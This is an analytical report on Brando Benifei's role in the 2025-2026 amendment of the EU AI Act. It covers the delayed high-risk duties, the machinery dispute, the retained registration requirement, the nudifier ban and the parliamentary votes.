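Advocates of delay often said that the Act was slowing European companies down. Benifei thinks people believe this partly because they look at the two or three companies that succeeded without regulation and overlook the accidents and lawsuits. He argues that people will adopt AI widely only if they trust it, as they trust household appliances that carry the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. He adds that one law for the whole EU spares start-ups from dealing with differing state laws like those emerging in the United States. In *La costruzione dell'AI Act* (2025), an article in an Italian law journal, he called legal certainty essential to the sustainable adoption of technology, but he did not discuss delay.

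Some large foreign companies had said they withheld products from the EU because European rules were unclear, and this is popular evidence against the Act. Benifei has also disputed that evidence. At the debate that Alfieri covered, he replied that the blocked products were part of a dispute over the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms.

The timing partly supports Benifei. The high-risk duties had not begun by 2025, so complying with them can't explain why Europe was already behind the United States and China. Companies may still have held back investment because they expected the duties, which is close to what Le Hénanff said in Berlin. The duties also can't have created much trust before they began, and Benifei gives no figures showing that regulation increases adoption.

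His comparison with the CE mark also helps his opponents. Manufacturers of toys and appliances usually have detailed standards to follow and, where the law requires an outside check, accredited bodies to do it. In 2025 much of that was missing for high-risk AI, so a CE mark on a hiring tool would have given an employer less information than one on a kettle, at least until the standards arrived. Benifei accepts that compliance takes work. He has called for public money to help companies with it, and he points out that small firms get preferential access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can test AI under an authority's guidance without risking penalties. Even with both measures, companies still wouldn't know what the missing standards will require.

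### People left without protection

Benifei is interested in the high-risk rules because he believes algorithms have already hurt people. In the law journal article, he recalls hearing from people wrongly flagged as fraudsters by opaque welfare algorithms and from workers excluded from jobs by automated selection. Elsewhere he mentions students whose academic prospects suffered because of a badly designed algorithm. Annex III covers these kinds of decisions, and postponing the high-risk duties also postpones the rights assessment in Article 27.

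However, keeping the August 2026 deadline would not have fixed those systems. The original Article 111 exempted most systems that were on the market by then, and even those used by welfare offices had until August 2030 to comply. Where a government had not appointed an authority, someone rejected by a new hiring tool in late 2026 might have had no regulator to make the tool's provider comply with the Act.

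The people a delay affects are those who will face systems that first reach the market during the extra sixteen months. The start date matters to them even if no inspector is ready, because a system that first reaches the market after the Article 111 cut-off stays subject to the duties, and an authority can enforce those duties later. In their November 2025 letter, Benifei and his colleagues warned in general terms that a delay would expose people to harm, but they did not mention that it could also move the cut-off. That would have been a much stronger argument than the sixteen months alone.

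## What did Benifei do in the 2026 negotiations, and what was the result?

Benifei took part in the 2026 negotiations as a shadow rapporteur, a weaker position than the one he had held on the original Act. Stieffatre's *Major digital files this year have their rapporteurs in European Parliament* lists the rapporteurs as Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, for the Internal Market Committee and McNamara for the Civil Liberties Committee. Benifei represented the Socialists in Kokalari's committee, and the Bulgarian member Kristian Vigenin represented them in McNamara's. Benifei could propose amendments and help negotiate compromises, but the two rapporteurs wrote the draft.

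He took up the role on 28 January, according to MP of the Week's *Brando BENIFEI* (2026), a profile that republishes Parliament's data. By then he had discussed the proposal with Siemens and with The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance. In February he met the European Trade Union Confederation about the Act. The profile's entries give the subject of each meeting but not what anyone said.

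Benifei made his clearest statement on the proposal before the negotiations, in a plenary debate on 25 November 2025. He supported cutting bureaucracy for small firms and wanted more resources and expertise for the AI Office. But he said it was "not acceptable to deregulate, remove transparency, delay expected measures, affect data protection", according to the translation on the Partei des Fortschritts website. He also warned that Europe would go "from omnibus to omnibus" without becoming more competitive unless it invested more and completed its capital market. The speech was short and covered the Commission's whole digital package, but together with his group's letter two weeks earlier, it gives a fair idea of what he wanted from the negotiations.

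### Parliament accepts the delay

In their draft, Kokalari and McNamara accepted the Commission's case for more time but turned its two latest possible dates into fixed ones. They also wanted the Commission to have compliance support ready in time to avoid another delay.

Other members then tabled more than 400 amendments. *Publication of the IMCO-LIBE draft report and amendments on the AI Omnibus*, a summary by the trade association European Outdoor Group, shows how widely they differed. The shortest proposed delay for stand-alone systems would have ended on 1 December 2026. Another amendment would have postponed only the duties that depend on technical standards. Two others would have delayed the rules for both groups of high-risk systems until August 2028, and one of these reproduced text that FESI, the sporting goods industry's federation, had drafted and sent to members.

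The summary identifies most amendments only by number, so it doesn't show which ones Benifei tabled. The short or partial delays would fit his speech better than the long ones, but any member sceptical of the delay could have proposed them.

The rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs had a near-final compromise by 11 March. Agence Europe's *MEPs finalise their negotiations on report revising AI Act* reported that it kept the fixed dates and added a ban on AI that generates sexual deepfakes. Benifei was one of these negotiators, though that doesn't show which parts he supported. The Council agreed its position on 13 March (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026) and kept the same timetable, so Parliament and the governments had little left to argue about on the dates when the trilogues began.

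The two committees adopted Parliament's position on 18 March by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. In the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*, McNamara called the position a compromise acceptable to "at least the centrist parties". The full Parliament approved it on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions.

### The machinery dispute

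The hardest part of the negotiations concerned AI in industrial products, which Annex I of the Act covers in two sections. For products in Section A, which originally included machinery, the high-risk duties apply directly, alongside the product's own safety law. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, the Act's requirements apply only once the EU writes them into that sector's law.

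Manufacturers wanted to move to the second arrangement. Siemens and ASML, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, called for machinery to be excluded, according to a news report that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre republished as *EU Council, Parliament agree to water down AI Act*. More than 50 industry associations had signed a joint letter organised by DIGITALEUROPE. In April, the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, told company bosses that he would push to "exempt industrial AI from the current regulatory straightjacket" where possible, according to Bracy's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*.

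The trilogue of 28 April ended without an agreement. In *AI trilogue* (2026), the Greens/EFA group blamed Merz's attempt to exempt German industry and said it had risked "huge uncertainty" for people and companies. Their concern about the timing was reasonable, because the original duties would start on 2 August if the talks failed. But the European Parliament had also argued in March for less stringent AI Act obligations for products already covered by sectoral laws, including medical devices, radio equipment and toys.

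Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May after nine hours in the third trilogue, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules*. They moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The Commission can now add health and safety requirements for AI to the EU's Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, a measure it adopts itself under powers the legislators give it. It has until August 2028 to do so.

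Medical devices and toys stayed under the Act's high-risk regime, as Taylor Wessing's *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) and Linklaters' *Omnibus Agreement* (2026) explain. Negotiators considered exempting them but did not, so reports that describe them as exempt are mistaken. The Commission is to deal with overlaps in other sectors through secondary legislation and guidelines.

DIGITALEUROPE said the machinery change would save a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer up to €600,000 in duplicated first-year costs. The figure comes from the same March 2025 study that business groups had cited to argue for delay. It is probably too high, because manufacturers will still have to make their AI safe under the Machinery Regulation. Nobody can calculate the actual savings until the Commission has written the new requirements.

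Trade unionists objected to that wait. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, describe a forklift whose AI should detect people and trigger the emergency brake, but fails to recognise a worker who steps out from behind some boxes. The driver gets no explanation, and no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Ståhl and Romani argue that moving machinery out of the Act leaves safeguards against such failures uncertain until 2028. Manufacturers can follow the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee.

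The two-year gap is mostly a result of the delay, since the high-risk duties for product-embedded systems now start in August 2028 anyway. Moving machinery out of the Act adds the separate risk that the Commission might finish its machinery rules late or make them weaker. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs, and an investigator would need an equivalent requirement in the machinery rules to find out why the forklift's brake failed.

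Ståhl and Romani also worry about any further narrowing of the term "safety component", which helps determine whether AI in a product is high-risk. Under the final law, functions that only assist users or improve performance don't automatically qualify as safety components if their failure poses no health or safety risk. An emergency brake should still qualify, because people can get hurt when it fails.

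### What became law

The table compares the main results with the positions Benifei took in the November letter and speech.

| Issue | Commission's proposal | What Parliament or its members sought | Final law | Match with Benifei's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties | Conditional start, by December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest | The same outer dates, but fixed | Fixed dates: 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | No; he opposed any delay |
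| Registration of systems their providers consider not high-risk | Abolish it | Several members' amendments would have kept it | Kept | Yes |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for generators already on the market | 2 February 2027 | 2 November 2026 | 2 December 2026 | Partly; a shorter delay |
| Sensitive data for checking bias | Allow for all AI systems, with safeguards | Only where strictly necessary | Only where strictly necessary, but for all AI systems | Partly |
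| Machinery | Stay under the Act | Lighter duties for products with their own safety laws | Moved to machinery safety law | No, as far as he opposed deregulation generally |
| "Nudifier" apps | No ban | Ban | Ban, with compliance by 2 December 2026 | A new protection he had not asked for in November |

Keeping registration is the outcome that best matches Benifei's position, because he had objected to removing transparency. It isn't evidence that he personally secured the change, since several members had tabled amendments to keep registration and the consumer group BEUC also wanted it.

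In February, members also disagreed about AI literacy, the source of most of the savings the Commission expected. Some wanted to keep companies' duty to train their staff, while others preferred official guidance. Parliament did not mention the outcome when it announced the final vote.

Benifei had also called for more central enforcement. The AI Office gained supervision of some systems built on general-purpose models, but the Commission had proposed this from the start, so it was hardly a concession to him. He did less well on regulatory sandboxes. In October 2025 he told Parliament that he had pushed for the original Act to make every member state set one up. The amended law gives governments until August 2027 to do so, a year longer than before.

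The "nudifier" ban followed a scandal over sexualised images generated by Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and was unrelated to the missing standards. Under the final text, providers may not sell systems in the EU that create child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, unless the systems have adequate technical safeguards. Organisations may not use AI to create such material either. Linklaters expects providers of general chatbots to comply by blocking certain prompts.

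### The votes in June

The committees approved the deal on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, as Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026) reported. In the plenary debate two weeks later, rapporteur Kokalari said that Parliament was "pressing the pause button on the AI Act", but co-rapporteur McNamara said that it was extending certain timelines while "preserving the AI Act's architecture", according to the European Parliament.

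Parliament passed the law on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. That was 146 fewer votes in favour than in March, mostly because the right had stopped supporting it. In March, the European Conservatives and Reformists had backed the committees' position but called it too weak, according to ECR Group's *ECR backs AI Omnibus but warns*. Of the 75 group members who voted in June, 62 abstained. Pisonero Hernández's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reported that their negotiator, Piotr Müller, said the text did too little to simplify the rules and support AI development. Two groups further to the right, Patriots for Europe and Europe of Sovereign Nations, made similar complaints.

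These three groups accounted for 135 of the 174 abstentions, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. Most abstainers therefore probably wanted more deregulation, the opposite of what Benifei wanted. Most opponents were on the other side, as 31 of the 57 votes against came from the Left group. In the debate, the Left and the Greens said the EU had "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the Act, though most Greens then voted for the deal.

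Benifei's group voted 114 for and 4 against, with 11 abstentions. According to *AI Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026), French Socialists were among those who refused to support the text. The group totals don't show how Benifei himself voted in March or June. He also appears to have given no public opinion of the deal, and Parliament's announcements quoted only Kokalari and McNamara.

In November the Socialists' letter had opposed any delay, but seven months later most of the group voted for a sixteen-month delay. Members could reasonably have voted for the deal while still thinking the Commission should never have proposed a delay. By mid-June, rejecting the deal would have left companies less than seven weeks before the high-risk duties began, and the deal also contained the registration requirement and the new ban.

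The Council adopted the law on 29 June at a meeting of employment, social and health ministers, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026).

### Critics on both sides, and the next reviews

Nine rights groups had asked Parliament and the Council to reject the deal. Their joint statement, Amnesty International's *EU*, said that the proposal "should never have been put forward" and that it rewarded industry lobbying. The groups were partly concerned about precedent. EDRi, a digital rights network that signed the statement, warned in *AI Omnibus deal* that EU digital law would stay "permanently open to pressure whenever safeguards become inconvenient". Benifei gave a similar warning about going from one omnibus to the next.

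BEUC's director general, Agustín Reyna, told IAPP that the deal created "dangerous loopholes" by taking some systems out of the Act and letting the Commission make later changes through delegated acts. But BEUC welcomed the registration requirement and the shorter delay for marking AI-generated content.

The industry group CCIA Europe, by contrast, called the postponement the "bare minimum" and said the deal simplified the rules too little. DIGITALEUROPE, another industry group, welcomed the deal's treatment of machinery but said that makers of medical devices, 95% of them small and medium-sized firms, would still face overlapping rules. Kai Zenner, who runs the office of the German centre-right member Axel Voss, thought the changes positive but minor, and told IAPP that EU digital law "still requires a major overhaul".

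These reactions support the rights groups' prediction that the pressure would continue, but they don't show that the delay caused it. Several of these organisations already wanted to change the substance of the Act before the Commission proposed anything.

There will be more opportunities to do so. In December 2025 the Commission separately proposed reducing the overlap for medical devices, a change DIGITALEUROPE still wants. The Commission is also running a Digital Fitness Check, a broader review of how EU digital laws work together, which could lead to further amendments. Taylor Wessing expects the secondary rules on overlaps between the Act and other product laws by August 2027, a year before the deadline for machinery.

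Late harmonised standards remain the main practical concern, because only Parliament and the Council can now move the dates. Raposo wrote in September 2026 that Brussels had only given itself more time. In early December 2026, about a year of that time remained for stand-alone systems.
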